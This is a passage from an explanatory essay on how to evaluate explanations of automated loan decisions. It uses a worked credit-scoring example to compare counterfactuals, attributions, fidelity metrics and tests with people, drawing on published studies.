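A more serious objection is that whoever provides the explanation may have a reason to make it less useful to the recipient. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank. The bank therefore has a reason to choose an explanation that gives her nothing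 to challenge.

A lender can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model itself, and the people with whom the method compares the applicant. On a set of German credit data that describes each person by 20 facts, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP gave different feature contributions for the two models in a case on which they agreed.

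Suppose the bank wants to avoid questions about why it counts years in the job. It could send our applicant the contributions 0, −3 and 0, which come from comparing her with someone who barely qualified for a loan. She might understand them perfectly without learning that more years in her job would have helped.

Bordt and colleagues advise outside examiners to ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation fits the model, an examiner has to be able to run the model on cases of her choice. But if she can do that, she can look for discrimination directly. This is good advice for an examiner, but our applicant can't run the model and has only the letter.

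Someone other than the bank could at least write the test. It could ask applicants who had read the letter with 0, −3 and 0 whether they would have got the loan with four years in the job. Many would say no, and the letter would score badly because of what it left out. The questions would have to change from time to time, or the bank could write letters that answered only those questions.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that for a complicated model there is no single true reason for a decision, so even an examiner with the source code couldn't say which explanation is correct. This seems right, but it doesn't make the explanations equally useful. Once we know the applicant wants to plan her next application, we have good reason to prefer a letter that covers her time in the job.

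A bank might also improve its score through persuasion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) treats people's satisfaction with an explanation and their comprehension as separate goals, and there is evidence that a gain in one doesn't always bring a gain in the other. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations, which people could act on, with empty ones and with no explanation. The useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, although not every comparison with the group given none was significant. People's ratings didn't differ significantly. A researcher who collected only ratings might have concluded that the empty explanations were as good as the useful ones.

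Tests of ability are harder to pass with a convincing but false reason, because it usually leads readers to wrong predictions. But if the bank gives a false reason, such as "other debts", in exactly the cases where the true one applies, readers can still predict correctly, so someone also has to check the letter's fidelity.

### What each kind of test costs

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

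| Level | What happens | Loan case | Cost and best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task | Loan officers use the explanations on real files | The most expensive, but gives the most direct evidence for that task |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people do a simplified task | Volunteers predict decisions about invented applicants | Cheaper and open to more people, and suits general questions, such as what people grasp under time pressure |
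| Functionally-grounded | A computer calculates a score without any participants | A program counts the facts in a letter or measures its fidelity | The cheapest, and suits measures that experiments with people have already validated, or methods that are still immature |

Most tests of understanding are human-grounded. The two main alternatives to understandability as a standard are success in the final task, which is application-grounded, and fidelity metrics, which are functionally grounded.

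Success in the final task is closest to what people want from an explanation. If applicants who receive one kind of letter get more loans the next time they apply, the bank has a strong reason to send it. But the bank might have to wait years to find out, and some applicants would succeed because they got a raise. An applicant can also succeed by following an instruction that she doesn't understand. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a comparison with explanations that people have written, since it may be easy to improve on no explanation.

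They hoped to connect the levels with a large table that had real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and experimental results in the cells. A computer could then look for the features of tasks and methods that matter, and predict which method would suit a new task. But filling each cell takes an experiment in a real application. Nine years later, *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, more modestly proposes that researchers pick one task and check whether an automated metric predicts how well people do it. Until they have checked, the benefit of a quality such as stability or brevity is only a hypothesis.

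### Do the standards rank methods differently?

The three levels often rank methods differently, and even fidelity metrics disagree with one another, so the bank can't rely on the cheapest level alone.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One, *sufficiency*, measures whether the facts an explanation names are enough to produce the output. Another, *comprehensiveness*, measures how much the model's support for the output drops when those facts are removed.

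The conflict appears in the version of the loan model that doubles the missed-payment penalty for anyone with less than two years in their job. An applicant with an income of $25,000, two missed payments and one year in the job scores 5 − 12 + 1 = −6. One explanation gives income as the reason for this score, and another gives missed payments. To remove a fact, we replace it with the average applicant's value ($50,000 in income, one missed payment or three years in the job).

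| Fact that the explanation names | Score if we keep only this fact | Score if we remove only this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 7 | 0 |

The sufficiency test ranks income above missed payments, because a low income alone leads to a refusal and two missed payments alone don't. The comprehensiveness test reverses that order, because removing the missed payments raises the score by 6 points and removing income raises it by 5. The missed payments lower this person's score so much only in combination with the short time in the job, and the sufficiency test considers them without it.

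Neither metric is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses such a metric has to justify it by the setting in which it is used. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for a refusal. The setting justified some of the choices in one bank's procedure for selecting reasons but didn't settle others. If the bank switched from understandability to fidelity, it would therefore still have to ask what its explanations are for.

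Other recent studies also find that metrics disagree about which explanation methods are best. Sarpong and Commey report that the method one metric ranks highest often ranks lowest on another, and advise researchers to use several metrics and publish the disagreements. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations for models that read documents, found that five fidelity metrics ranked methods similarly but two others agreed with none of the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and tested them on new cases. Its rankings of four methods had average correlations of only about 0.45 and 0.43 with those of two established fidelity metrics, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

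Automated metrics also predict people's responses poorly. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak links between such metrics and people's ratings of counterfactuals, and combining several metrics often made the predictions worse. Since people can rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive, this is weaker evidence against the metrics than it may seem. Baer and colleagues describe two more informative studies. One compared three kinds of heat map using fidelity metrics, self-ratings and tests of understanding, and found that the best kind depended on which measure was used. The other found no relationship between fidelity metrics and how well people classified images with an AI system's help.

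In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues reduced a heat map's accuracy from 70% to 55% and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more in the accuracy of people's predictions. A fidelity metric would score the 70% map clearly higher, but people would gain little from it. However, people with the 70% maps were already close to guessing, so they couldn't have done much worse. Perfect maps did help more, so fidelity matters to people, but the benefit isn't proportional to the metric's score.

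Simplified tests with people aren't a safe substitute for the real task either, as the experiments with photographs of meals showed.

### Starting from the purpose

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expects such disagreement, because people who pursue different ends need different means. He asks what someone wants explained, to whom and why, and the answers determine which instruments, such as LIME or counterfactuals, they should use.

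The choice depends on the person's question and goal as well as the audience. An applicant with an interest in machine learning may ask both why the bank refused her and how the model works inside, and she needs a different explanation for each. Buchholz reports that counterfactuals seem to suit people who want to contest a decision but not people who want a better result next time, because counterfactuals ignore how one fact in a person's life affects another. Krishnan's concerns are relevant here because fairness can also be someone's goal in seeking an explanation.

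This account reflects the purpose of an explanation better than any metric does. But it usually identifies several suitable methods without ranking them, and it doesn't measure how well a method works. A test of ability can do both, if the purpose determines which ability to test.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose our applicant wants to reapply, and an auditor is investigating her complaint. The bank could give either of them one of four explanations:

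- **Formula:** the scoring formula and the required score of 6.
- **Attribution:** "Compared with the average applicant, your income counted −2, your missed payments −3 and your years in the job −2."
- **Counterfactual:** "You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, an income of at least $55,000 or at least four years in the job."
- **Surrogate rule:** "We refuse anyone with two or more missed payments."

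Before ranking them, we have to say what each person needs.

| | Applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Has never used a weighted sum | Works with formulas every day |
| Aspect | What would change her own result | How the model treats applicants in general |
| Ability | Intervening | Assessing the whole model |
| Test | Say which of six plans would get her the loan | Answer four questions about the model |
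| Required fidelity | Correct for her and for the plans she might follow | Correct for every possible applicant |

The applicant's six plans all assume that her two missed payments stay on her record.

| Plan | Score | Loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on $40,000 until she has four years in the job | 6 | Yes |
| Get a raise to $55,000 now | 6 | Yes |
| Earn $50,000 and have three years in the job | 7 | Yes |
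| Get a raise to $50,000 now | 5 | No |
| Move to a new employer for $55,000 and apply at once | 5 | No |
| Accept a cut to $30,000 and have four years in the job | 4 | No |

The auditor has to answer these questions:

1. Does the model ever approve someone with five missed payments? (Yes, on a high enough income.)
2. Can time in the job alone decide a case? (Yes.)
3. Does a longer time in the job ever lower a score? (No.)
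4. Does a higher income ever lower a score? (No.)

The next table shows how many answers a careful reader could draw from each explanation, assuming the applicant can't use the formula at all.

| Explanation | Applicant's six plans | Auditor's four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6 can't tell | 4 right |
| Attribution | 6 can't tell | 4 can't tell |
| Counterfactual | 3 right, 3 can't tell | 1 right, 3 can't tell |
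| Surrogate rule | 3 right, 3 wrong | 2 right, 2 wrong |

For the applicant, the counterfactual ranks first because it shows whether the plan to stay for four years and both plans that involve only a raise would work. The attribution shows that more income and more time would help, but not how much she needs, so it ties with the formula. The surrogate rule ranks last. It predicts a refusal every time, so it gives her three right answers, which is no better than tossing a coin, and it would lead her to give up three plans that would work.

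For the auditor, the formula ranks first because it can be used to answer every question. The counterfactual is a distant second because it shows that time in the job can decide a case but gives no information about people with five missed payments. The attribution is third, and the surrogate rule is last again because it leaves out the exceptions the auditor is looking for.

The ranking depends on the details. If the bank put the formula into an online calculator, the applicant could check all six plans, and the formula would rank first for her too. If the auditor had a hundred files instead of one, she could probably work out the weights from either the attributions or the counterfactuals. Adding "usually" to the rule would change the wrong answers it produces to "can't tell".

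Real applicants may also do worse than the careful reader in the table. The counterfactual doesn't cover a move to a new employer, but someone in a hurry might read "an income of at least $55,000" and quit her job for a better-paid one. Buchholz describes this weakness, and a test with real applicants would show how common the mistake is. The bank could make the mistake less likely by adding that the figure applies only if she stays in her current job.
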